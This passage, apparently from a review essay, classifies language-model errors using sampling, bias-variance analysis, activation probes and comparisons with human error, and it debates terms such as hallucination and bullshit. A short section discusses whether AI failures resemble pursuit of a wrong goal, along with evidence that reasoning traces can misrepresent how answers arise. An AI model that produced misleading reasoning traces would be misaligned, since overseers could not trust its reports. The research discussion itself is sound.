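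But people can use such factors to excuse almost any failure. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse on letter puzzles when the puzzles used a scrambled alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting, and that models counted badly without a code tool. To settle a dispute like this, researchers have to specify the conditions under which the model should succeed and then test it under them.

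### One question, a hundred answers

The simplest test is to repeat the question. Suppose a researcher asks a model two factual questions 100 times each, starting a new conversation every time.

| Answers out of 100 | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 40 | 4 |
| Most common wrong answer | 10 | 94 |
| Other wrong answers | 50 (five answers, ten times each) | 2 (the same answer twice) |

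The model gets question A wrong more often than right, but it gives the right answer four times as often as any single wrong answer. On question B, it gives the same wrong answer nearly every time.

Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, define the truth margin as the share of right answers minus the share of the most common wrong one. It is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 for question A and 0.04 − 0.94 = −0.90 for question B. They prove that if the margin is positive and the answers are independent draws, taking the most common answer becomes more reliable with more samples. If the margin is negative, more samples make the wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

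The counts measure only how consistent the errors are, so they don't show that the errors on question A are slips and those on question B are mistakes. Errors can be scattered even if the model never learned the answer. For example, it may name dozens of different cities as the birthplace of an obscure person. The four right answers to question B might be lucky guesses, or they might come from a correct association that a stronger wrong one usually overrides. We need another test to find out whether the model has learned the right answer.

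Real errors show both patterns. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, sampled 30 answers to each question in a trivia dataset and grouped the questions by the answers they got. Some questions got the right answer most of the time, some got the same wrong answer at least half the time, some got a right and a wrong answer at similar rates, and others got more than ten different answers. These groups and refusals to answer covered 96 per cent of the errors of one model, Mistral-7b-instruct.

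Shen and Yao studied multiple-choice questions on which a vote over 20 answers had failed. The wrong answers clustered more than random choice would predict, and on many questions every wrong answer was the same. Some clustering follows from how they selected the questions, since a vote can only fail if some wrong answer is popular. But they found that the clustering was stronger in larger models and in models built for reasoning, so repeated sampling may become less useful as models improve.

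Persistent errors can also be very specific. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) varied the numbers in question templates and found that failures were concentrated on a small set of values and recurred across samples. A developer who finds one of these values can therefore expect the model to fail on it again.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians have a standard way of separating scattered error from persistent error. If a system gives a numerical answer over many runs, its average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

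average of (answer − truth)² = (average answer − truth)² + average of (answer − average answer)²

The first term on the right is the squared bias, and the second is the variance. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy has a squared error of 4, all of it bias. One that reads two kilos heavy half the time and two kilos light the other half also has a squared error of 4, but all of it is variance.

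For questions with a fixed set of possible answers, we can write each response as a list with a 1 for the chosen answer and a 0 for every other, then add up the squared differences from the list for the correct answer. A right response scores 0 and a wrong one scores 2. The average error on question A is 1.20, of which 0.42 is squared bias and 0.78 is variance. On question B it is 1.92, of which 1.81 is squared bias and 0.11 is variance. Variance is therefore 65 per cent of the error on A and 6 per cent on B. On a benchmark containing just these two questions, variance would be 29 per cent of the total error, which is far from the share on either question, so it helps to look at individual questions as well as the total.

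Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, called this fraction "error-incoherence" and measured it for three leading models of 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and for the Qwen3 family of open models. They collected at least 30 responses per question. For the science and general-knowledge tests, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and took three samples with each. They also ran coding agents 30 times on each of 500 real software problems and recorded which unit tests the code passed. Their main results for the multiple-choice tests use a different error formula, but the squared-error formula gave similar results.

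The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions also take longer, so difficulty might explain this. To check, the researchers split the responses to each question at that question's median length. The longer half still had more variance, although accuracy was about the same in both halves.

Model size had a less regular effect. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less consistent, though this trend was noisy, and the Llama 3 models did not follow it on the general-knowledge test.

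Hägele and colleagues concluded that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post, RobertM objected that a model can have almost no error and still count as highly incoherent, because the measure is a fraction. A broken program that always gives the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent. In the comments, members of the research team agreed that they had overstated some implications and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for the measure, but they stood by the finding about length. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* disputes how much the length experiment can establish, and *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that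 "incoherence" covers several problems that need different fixes.

The more modest name fits what the experiments measured. They are good evidence about whether errors repeat, which someone sorting errors needs to know first, but much weaker evidence about goals. A model that always picks the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has a large bias, but it may just not know the chemistry.

### Looking for the right answer inside the model

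As a model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called activations at each of its layers. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the model's answer is right. If the probe correctly identifies the model's wrong answers, the activations held information that the output did not reflect.

Orgad and colleagues did this in 2024 with four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Their probes worked best when applied to the answer itself, such as the word "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7b-instruct on trivia questions, a probe there had an 85 per cent chance of ranking a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, compared with 71 per cent for a probe at the end of the response.

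They then used the probe to choose among 30 answers to the same question. This made little difference on trivia questions that the model usually got right. But where the model was usually wrong, or showed no clear preference, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases. Many of those errors were therefore like slips, in that the right answer was among the samples and the probe could identify it from the activations. The probes did not transfer well to different kinds of tasks, where they rarely beat a simple check of the model's output probabilities.

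Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separated wrong answers that a model gives because it lacks a fact from those it gives despite having it. ("Hallucination" here means a factually wrong answer.) They asked each question six times to determine whether the model had the fact. They classed the model as lacking the fact if it never answered correctly and as having it if it answered correctly all six times, and they excluded everything in between.

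The researchers then changed the prompt for the questions the model knew. The mildest version asked for factual and precise answers, and the harshest began with three wrong answers to other questions. Across three models and two sets of questions, error rates on the known questions now ranged from 4 to 24 per cent. Even the request for accuracy caused errors. With that prompt, Mistral-7B changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific.

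Simhi and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to answer factually regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected between 9 and 51 per cent of the errors made despite knowledge, depending on the model and prompt, but at most about 3 per cent of the errors made from ignorance. The difference is partly due to selection, because the first group contains only questions the model had already answered correctly six times. Still, the label helped predict which errors a simple fix could correct, and few labels for AI errors have been shown to do even that.

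### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) later found knowledge that repeated sampling misses. They generated 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions and compared a probe's ranking of the answers with the best ranking they could get from the models' output probabilities. The probe's relative advantage averaged 40 per cent, but it was 57 per cent for Gemma and only 14 per cent for Llama. On 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. A researcher relying on sampling alone would have classified all of those errors as ignorance.

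Confidence also turned out to be a poor guide to whether an error was a slip or a mistake. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documented errors that models made with high certainty even though they knew the right answer. In *HACK* (2025), these high-certainty errors made up between 9 and 43 per cent of the errors models made despite knowing the answer, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

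Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) challenged the probes themselves in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the name and the city often appear together. The same association helps it answer correctly that he studied there. To find these errors, they blocked the model's access to the person's name and measured how much its output changed. On a Llama model, existing detection methods scored between 0.48 and 0.69 at telling association errors from right answers, where 0.5 is chance, and between 0.86 and 0.93 on errors that did not depend on the name. So the activations mostly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, and a probe can do well on average while missing the most plausible errors.

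In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models' behaviour instead of probing their activations, which outsiders usually cannot inspect in frontier models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each of 13 models the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. If the model usually supplied the fact, they counted it as encoded. They counted it as known only if the model also usually answered four separate questions about it correctly, two of them in reverse. For example, a model might correctly answer where Oasis played their first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

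GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. They failed to recall roughly 26 to 34 per cent when they answered without reasoning first, and 11 or 12 per cent when they reasoned. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts they could not recall directly. When the models could pick from a list, they handled reversed questions about as well as direct ones, so they could recognise answers they had failed to produce. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) likewise reported that models could spot their own false answers if they had enough relevant knowledge.

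Small models from a few years ago made most of their factual errors because they had not encoded the facts. The smallest model Calderon and colleagues tested had failed to encode 85 per cent of the facts. Most of the frontier models' remaining errors on this test are closer to lapses, and training on more facts would do little to fix them. That conclusion may not hold for obscure material outside Wikipedia, or for errors of reasoning, where there is no passage to complete.

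### How stable are the labels?

An error can move from one class to another when the model's settings change. If a model gives the right one-word answer a probability of 0.40 and a wrong one 0.45, its error will look like a slip at a temperature of 1, because it will sometimes answer correctly, and like a mistake at zero, because it will always give the wrong answer. The reasoning budget has a similar effect, since many of the failures that Calderon and colleagues recorded disappeared once the models could reason.

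Some changes to the prompt also affect the result. Calderon and colleagues found that reversing a question made a clear difference, while rewording it had no significant effect. Simhi and colleagues reported that other temperatures and numbers of samples gave similar labels for what a model knew, but they had kept only the clearest cases. Two laboratories that use the same procedure should therefore agree well on those cases but could easily disagree about the rest. It makes sense to report the settings along with the label, because an error classified as a failure of recall when the model answers without reasoning can disappear when it reasons.

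A deeper objection to activation probes is that they might find the right answer in a form the model cannot use. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can sometimes decode a feature from a network even when it contributes little to what the network does. For the 9 per cent of questions in Gekhman and colleagues' study, the probe could identify the right answer from the model's activations, but only after the researchers had supplied that answer. Calling such an error slip-like stretches the definition, because the probe, rather than the model, identified the answer. Behavioural tests like those of Simhi and of Calderon avoid the problem by requiring the model to give the right answer itself.

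A reasoning trace that contains the right answer may not show that the model had it, because traces can misrepresent what produced the output. Shen and Yao asked models for an immediate answer and then had them reason through the same question. When the immediate answer was wrong, Qwen3-8B repeated it after reasoning 26 per cent of the time on one benchmark and 62 per cent on another. A long argument for an answer is therefore weak evidence that the argument produced it. The repeated errors don't prove that the traces were unfaithful, though, because faithful reasoning can also repeat an error.

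Investigators also cannot rely on the model to judge between its own answers. When Qwen3-8B's answer partway through its reasoning differed from its final one, Shen and Yao asked it to choose between them without saying which was which. It chose the final answer more than 95 per cent of the time. When only the earlier answer was right, the model chose it 7 per cent of the time on one of the two benchmarks and never on the other.

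### When voting helps

The practical value of all this is that consistency and knowledge together suggest what to try next.

| | The model has the right answer | The model lacks the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors scatter | Take a vote over several samples | Let it look the answer up, or decline to answer |
| The same error repeats | Change the prompt, allow more reasoning, or ask a different model | Look the answer up or retrain; a vote will confirm the error |

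In the invented example, a vote over many samples would almost always get question A right and question B wrong. Hägele and colleagues measured the effect of averaging up to 32 of o4-mini's responses to each science question. Variance was inversely proportional to the number of responses averaged, so averaging ten left about a tenth of the variance, while bias stayed the same.

Probability estimates have the same limitation. *Latent Coherence* (2026) reported that some frontier models gave inconsistent probabilities even after rewording, and that sampling would not remove these errors. A fixed correction would not work either, because the inconsistencies differed from item to item. They were still a useful warning, since the least consistent answers had two to five times the error of the consistent ones.

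For persistent errors, Shen and Yao had three other models answer the question whenever a model's intermediate and final answers disagreed. The three models saw neither answer, and their votes decided the outcome. This raised the accuracy of a small Qwen3 model from 59 to 66 per cent on questions that require combining several facts. Some of the gain may reflect stronger models on the panel, one of which had 70 billion parameters. Because the panel is used only when the two answers differ, the method also misses any error that the first model makes in both.

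Voting is harder for agents because many of their actions cannot be undone. The engineer can, however, ask the agent to propose its command ten times before running any. If eight proposals would delete "archive-logs" and two would delete "archive", a vote will probably save the backups. If all ten would delete "archive", the command will pass the vote, and the backups will survive only if the agent lacks permission to delete them or something other than the same model checks the command.

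## Do AI systems err where people err?

Many workplace safeguards depend on knowing how people fail. Casinos rotate their dealers because someone who does the same task for too long starts to make mistakes, and hospital staff write on a patient's limb so that the surgeon operates on the right one. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, use these examples to argue that AI needs new safeguards, because its errors follow a different pattern. They make three claims about language models:

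- Their errors do not cluster by topic. A person who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, but a model may be as likely to fail at calculus as to suggest that cabbages eat goats.
- Their errors do not come with an admission of ignorance. People who are bad at calculus often say "I don't know", while a model sounds equally sure whether it is right or wrong.
- They are inconsistent. A model may show that it knows what makes a product profitable and then, in effect, forget what money is.

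The essay appeared in January 2025. Later evidence contradicts its first claim, supports a weaker version of its second, and shows that people share some of the inconsistency described in its third.

### Clusters, confidence and consistency

AI errors cluster by type of question, but the clusters are hard to predict. *BrainBench* (2026) sorted trick questions by type and found that average accuracy ranged from 40 per cent, on questions with an unstated physical constraint, to 95 per cent on the easiest type. On questions about negations and exceptions, GPT-5.4 scored 47 per cent with extended reasoning, while the older and smaller GPT-4o Mini scored 73 per cent. Weak spots also differ between developers' models. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol did best on wordplay, riddles and rhymes, while a different kind of puzzle was among the easiest for the Claude models, though some of these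 groups contained only 13 puzzles. A reviewer can learn where a particular model tends to fail only by testing it, and has to test again when the model changes.

AI models rarely make absurd errors on easy questions, at least in exams. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models questions from four sets of exams that real students had taken. Of the third of questions that students found easiest, most of the models failed on at most 1.3 per cent. The models also often found it easy to answer questions that students found hard. On the American medical licensing exam, over 90 per cent of the models solved 70 per cent of the questions in the hardest third. Difficulty for students correlated only weakly with difficulty for models (0.13 to 0.39), partly because the models got so many questions right that there was little variation in difficulty to measure.

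Li and colleagues also compared the models' errors with their ratings of each question's difficulty. On average, models rated a question they got wrong as harder than one they got right 56 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. GPT-5 did so 67 per cent of the time. This is a weak test of self-knowledge, because the models were rating difficulty for students and had the correct answer in front of them. *HACK* measured certainty more directly and found some uncertainty in most of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer. Readers don't see that uncertainty unless the model states it. Schneier and Sanders are therefore right that a confident tone is a poor guide to accuracy, but wrong if they mean that models have no usable signal of their own uncertainty.

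On consistency, the repeated-sampling experiments found both scattered and persistent errors, so neither pattern is typical of all AI errors. Models also change their answers when an irrelevant detail of the question changes. Schneier and Sanders concede that people do this too, as survey researchers know well. To measure how much, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios. One scenario said that the coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, then asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. It gets colder, since it isn't on the stove, and 79 per cent of people said so. When the researchers replaced the coffee with stew, fewer than 1 per cent said it would get colder.

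Participants in a second group tended to repeat their error when they saw a question again, and some defended it, so people weren't just guessing or failing to pay attention. Gemma-4-12b, a small open model, was even more sensitive to details of wording than people were. But GPT-5.2 got 87 per cent of the main set of scenarios right and DeepSeek-R1 got 90 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for people. These results make it hard to argue that an erratic response to wording separates machines from people.

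### Measuring whether two systems fail together

Two systems can have the same accuracy and fail on completely different questions. Researchers use error consistency to measure how much the failures overlap. It is Cohen's kappa with agreement defined as two systems both being right or both being wrong on the same item, rather than two coders choosing the same category.

Suppose a person and a model each label the same 100 photographs, and each gets 80 right. If their errors were unrelated, the model would fail on a fifth of the 20 photographs the person got wrong, or four. They would both be right on 64, so they would agree on 68. Kappa measures how far their actual agreement exceeds this chance level.

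| Both wrong | Both right | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 12 | 72 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the middle row, for example, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50. Accuracy is 80 per cent in every row.

If the person checks the model's labels and misses exactly the errors they would have made themselves, four wrong labels remain in the first row and all 20 in the last. Errors that resemble ours are easier to anticipate, but a human reviewer is also less likely to catch them. That would be one drawback of training models to make more human-like mistakes, which Schneier and Sanders suggest developers could do.

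*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced the measure to compare people with image-recognition networks. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. Some pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. On these, the average kappa was 0.33 between two people, but 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. ResNet-50 had a kappa of 0.71 with CORnet-S, a network its designers modelled on the primate visual system. More accurate networks were no closer to people on these pictures, although they were somewhat closer on silhouettes.

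A low kappa can partly reflect a gap in accuracy, as *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) points out. In the silhouette test, people were right 75 per cent of the time and the networks 54 per cent. Even if the networks had failed on every silhouette that people failed on, kappa could have reached only about 0.56. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) discusses a proposal to account for this by rescaling kappa between its theoretical limits.

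Newer vision models seem closer to people. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values between 0.15 and 0.45, which it still describes as evidence of large differences. The top of that range is above the 2020 figure for two people, but the pictures were different, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

Kappa also ignores which wrong answer each system gave, a limitation that *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) notes. This omission matters for language models. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) tested open models on 3,202 multiple-choice questions with known student answers. When a model was wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong answer between 49 and 59 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance among three wrong options. Together with Li and colleagues' results, this suggests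 that models and students often struggle with different questions but tend to choose the same wrong answers when they fail.

The resemblance may fade as models improve. In Studdiford and Lupyan's study, Gemma-4-12b matched people best. Its accuracy across question types had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, but it got only 61 per cent of the scenarios right. The strongest models matched people less well because they avoided mistakes that people often made.

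### Familiar puzzles with a changed detail

The most human-looking AI errors occur when someone alters a famous puzzle. In one old problem, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour, but proving this takes some ingenuity. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) changes the 13 to 15. Now they obviously can, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and they all turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 gave the correct answer, but by working through the method of the original proof, without finding the simple pairing.

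They made trivial versions of 97 puzzles in this way. GPT-4o solved 75 per cent of the originals but only 20 per cent of the trivial versions, and o3, a later reasoning model, fell from 88 to 74 per cent. On 22 of the trivial versions, o1 gave a wrong answer with a solution that closely followed the original puzzle's.

To check whether the models simply couldn't do the easy problems, the researchers rewrote 64 of them with the same logic in a new setting, so that the chameleons became football fans who switch teams. Every model did better on the rewritten problems, with GPT-4o rising from 33 to 52 per cent and o3 from 75 to 80. So at least some of the errors came from the original problems' resemblance to puzzles the models had memorised.

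Other teams have found the same thing. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 149 variations of 25 puzzles. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but did worse than people on the variations. More structured prompts helped but didn't close the gap. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), o1's score on a set of picture problems fell from 98 to 30 per cent after small changes to the problems, even with five attempts at each.

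Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, compared newer models with people. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 85 per cent on 30 genuine riddles and 51 per cent on the altered ones. The 100 people did better on the altered riddles, scoring 81 per cent, compared with 51 per cent on the genuine ones. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 91 per cent involved looking for a trick that wasn't there.

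The models answered without extended reasoning, so these figures probably overstate the problem for anyone who leaves it on. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than the rest, scoring 91 per cent across both kinds of riddle.

Fascendini and colleagues conclude that people reason more flexibly than the models, but people had much less chance to make the models' error. The researchers discarded only eight of 600 human answers because the participant already knew the riddle, so hardly anyone had a memorised answer that could interfere. The models had memorised many answers, and some could recite much of a genuine riddle when given its first 40 per cent. The better the models remembered a riddle, the worse they did on its altered version. A fairer comparison would use people who had memorised the originals.

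### Similarity matching and frequency gambling

Reason called errors like these "strong-but-wrong" because the person does something well practised in a situation that calls for something else. He explained them by two processes that retrieve knowledge from memory. In similarity matching, the mind finds stored items that resemble the current situation. Often several items match about equally well, because the person has noticed only some of the relevant features. In frequency gambling, the mind then chooses whichever of these items it has used most often.

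When Norman drove past the turning for the fish shop, the route there had been the same as his route home until that point, and he kept driving home because he had taken that route far more often. The chameleon puzzle is much the same, since the altered version shares nearly every word with the original, which is on many websites along with its solution.

The frequency half of this has a close counterpart in research on language models. Because developers train these models to predict the next word of internet text, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that a model would do better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this was still true of o1. One task was to decode messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number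 of places along the alphabet. When the message was a very likely piece of text, o1 decoded it correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent when it was very unlikely.

How common a task was still affected o1 somewhat, though less than it had affected older models. Forming an acronym from the second letter of each word is much rarer than using the first letter. Nearly every older model did worse on the rare version. o1 was almost perfect on both, but it produced far more reasoning tokens for the rare one. An unusual task can therefore be harder for a model even when the model is accurate, and a test that measures only accuracy would miss this.

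The comparison is imperfect because Reason's gamble happens when the cues leave several candidates open, whereas a cipher determines every letter of the answer. If o1 decoded each letter reliably, it would not need to guess. The two accounts are compatible only if o1's working is sometimes incomplete and it fills the gap with a likely word. McCoy and colleagues similarly suggest that generating text favours likely words at each step, including the steps of the hidden reasoning.

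Studdiford and Lupyan looked for the cause inside the models. They identified some attention heads, the components that pass information between words, that responded to the particular objects in a story (such as a painting or a mountain) and others that responded to the abstract relation between them. Switching off the first kind made Gemma-4-12b's answers much less like people's, while switching off the second kind had less effect than switching off heads at random. The human-like errors therefore seem to depend on matching the content of the question, which is roughly what similarity matching would predict. The researchers could not run this test on the strongest commercial models or on people.

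"Strong-but-wrong" works well as a category for AI. Coders can apply it consistently, since a human coder and an AI judge had a kappa of 0.81 to 0.83 when they classified the riddle answers as literal, inventive or ambiguous. It predicts which wrong answer the model will give, and it suggests a remedy, which is to reword the question so that it is less like the familiar version. The main adjustment is that a model's habits come from the frequency of text rather than from past actions, as a person's do, so predicting its errors requires knowing what is common on the internet.

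### Potemkin understanding

Teachers assume that a student who can define a haiku properly will usually recognise one. Exams rely on this kind of assumption because they test only a few of the things a student might do with an idea. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that the assumption fails for AI. In their framework, people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions, called a keystone set, will identify anyone who has it wrong. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers those questions correctly but still gets the concept wrong elsewhere. The term refers to Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

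In one example, GPT-4o explains the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but fills a gap in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then correctly identifies the word as not rhyming.

To measure how often this happens, they chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Seven models defined each concept, and 94 per cent of the definitions were right. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to say whether an example fitted the concept, produce an example under some constraint, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

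| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 0.55 | About 27 per cent |
| Generate an example | 0.40 | 40 per cent |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40 per cent |

The two columns differ in the first row because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for classification. Random guessing would get half of those questions wrong, so doubling the rate makes a score of 1 equivalent to guessing.

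The models also often contradicted their own earlier answers when they judged examples they had produced. The incoherence score, again doubled, was 0.64 for GPT-4o but only 0.03 for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. Some reasoning models of early 2025 therefore already showed little of this incoherence, though o3-mini still did badly on another of the paper's tests, in which models graded answers to questions they had made up.

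The comparison with people is the weak point because there was no human control group. Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples of the failures that people who understood the concept wouldn't make them. That is plausible for the rhyme, but less so for constructing a game with particular strategic properties, which many economics students would get wrong after reciting the definition. People also fail on much simpler concepts. Studdiford and Lupyan cite earlier experiments in which people who could state the rule for odd and even numbers often mistook 798 for an odd number.

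Reason's scheme already covers such errors, since failing to apply a good rule is one of his rule-based mistakes. Models would differ from people only in how often they make them. If, for example, people who can define a concept misapply it 5 per cent of the time and models 40 per cent, an exam that works for people will badly overrate a model. The experiment makes such a gap likely for the models of 2024 and early 2025, but nobody can say how large it is without testing people on the same questions.

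### Which safeguards carry over?

Models don't get tired, but they do make more errors as a task gets longer. Malek and colleagues asked GPT-4o to count how often each of six words appeared in a passage. It succeeded within five attempts 75 per cent of the time for shorter passages and 30 per cent for longer ones. Small errors also add up. If each step is 99 per cent reliable, a task with 100 steps will go entirely right only about 37 per cent of the time. The equivalent of rotating tired workers is to split a long job into short ones and check the result of each. Switching to a different model may help less than expected, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to share errors, especially the more accurate models.

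To double-check a model's answer, Schneier and Sanders recommend asking the same question many times in slightly different words, which a human colleague wouldn't tolerate. The puzzle experiments suggest that rewording may not be enough. If the model has memorised something close to the question, the new version should also change the setting.

Surgical teams also count their instruments before closing the patient, and this safeguard needs no adjustment for AI. The count works whether the surgeon was tired, distracted or badly trained, because it checks only the result. After an AI agent has cleared a disk, a short script that confirms every backup file still exists would work the same way.

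## Do "hallucination" and "laziness" say what went wrong?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of asking three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, with dates from 2002 to 2007, and every title and date was wrong. Most people would call these answers hallucinations. If a chatbot wrote half of a program and left the user to finish it, they would probably call it lazy.

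"Hallucination" and "laziness" describe what the user sees, but they also suggest a cause. "Hallucination" suggests that the model perceived something that wasn't there, and "laziness" suggests that it could have done the work but was unwilling. If the suggested cause is wrong, an engineer who relies on it will look for the fix in the wrong place.

### What "hallucination" covers

"Hallucination" originally had a more positive meaning. Around 2000, researchers used "hallucinating" to describe how their programs invented plausible detail when enlarging blurred photographs of faces. Machine translation researchers later used the word to criticize fluent output that had little to do with the original sentence. Both groups could compare the output with a source picture or text. Chatbots often answer questions without such a source, and people now use the word for almost any confident false statement.

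Many classifications therefore separate two kinds of hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts what the user supplied, as when a contract specifies 30 days' notice and the summary gives 60. An extrinsic hallucination, such as the invented dissertation titles, contradicts the training data or the outside world. The distinction determines what a coder should check the answer against. It also helps in choosing a remedy, because a web search might have found the right dissertation but would do little for a model that misreads a contract it already has.

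Coders can still disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues define it as a plausible falsehood, but note that others define it as text with no basis in the training data or the prompt. Suppose a model has never come across someone's birthday, guesses 4 March, and happens to be right. The guess is a hallucination under the second definition but not the first, because it is true.

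"Hallucination" also covers both slips and mistakes. Simhi and colleagues used it for errors made when a model lacks the relevant knowledge and for errors made despite having it, and the two need different remedies.

### Confabulation and bullshit

Some people prefer "confabulation", which neurologists use for patients with damaged memories who fill the gaps with invented events and believe them. In its profile of generative AI risks, NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term for false content that a system states confidently. It fits better than "hallucination" because it doesn't imply that a chatbot has senses. It does imply a gap in memory, which supplying the missing information could fill, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which giving models access to search reduced their false statements. But a model can also give a wrong answer when it has the right one.

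Another candidate is "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter doesn't care whether what they say is true, while a liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a visiting politician who says that the people make this town the wonderful place it is, without knowing or caring whether that is true.

Fisher was partly responding to Hicks, Humphries and Slater, three philosophers who argued in 2024 that "bullshitting" describes what ChatGPT does better than "lying" or "hallucinating". They distinguish "hard" bullshit, where the speaker intends to mislead the audience about their aims, from "soft" bullshit, where the speaker has no such intention. They count a speaker as indifferent to the truth if it simply has no attitude towards it, so on their account ChatGPT is at least a soft bullshitter, even if it has no mind.

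Fisher thinks this argument skips a step. If ChatGPT has no mind, it is unclear that it says anything, any more than stones on a beach greet people when they happen to spell "hi". And something that says nothing can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says. Under the definition she proposes, even a mindless machine bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true.

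On this definition, language models can bullshit but don't have to. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT about the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell into a pond. It described him losing his balance and emerging soaked with a good-natured smile. In November, it answered the same prompt by saying there was no record of the incident. To Fisher, ChatGPT seemed to have begun checking its answers. It may have, but two conversations are weak evidence, since sampling can produce different answers from the same model. OpenAI might also have trained it to be wary of odd questions about famous people, which wouldn't require it to check anything.

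Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that Fisher and other critics answered the case for the term "bullshit" only partly or not at all. He holds that this case has implausible implications and that its broader aims are incoherent. He also presents evidence that the term does harm in education by undermining efforts to reduce the risks of AI tools and hiding some of their possible uses.

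The label "bullshit" also can't help a coder sort errors. If ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth, all of its answers are bullshit, including the correct ones. Fisher's version is more useful because researchers could test whether a model assesses an answer before giving it. The probe experiments suggest that something inside a model often tracks whether a statement is true, although the model may not use that information.

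### Why a trained model guesses

Kalai and colleagues, three of the four from OpenAI, explain why language models make false statements without referring to perception or sincerity. They discuss the two main stages of training in turn.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that the model would still produce falsehoods even if every statement in that text were true. The proof compares writing true statements with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is true.

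Suppose there are V valid statements and E possible errors. We can turn the language model into a judge by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E and rejecting the rest. We then test the judge on a mixture, half of it true statements from the training text and half of it errors picked at random. Kalai and colleagues show that

model's error rate ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − V/E − δ

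Here δ measures poor calibration, which is the gap between how often the model's own statements would pass the judge and how often statements from the real text would. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

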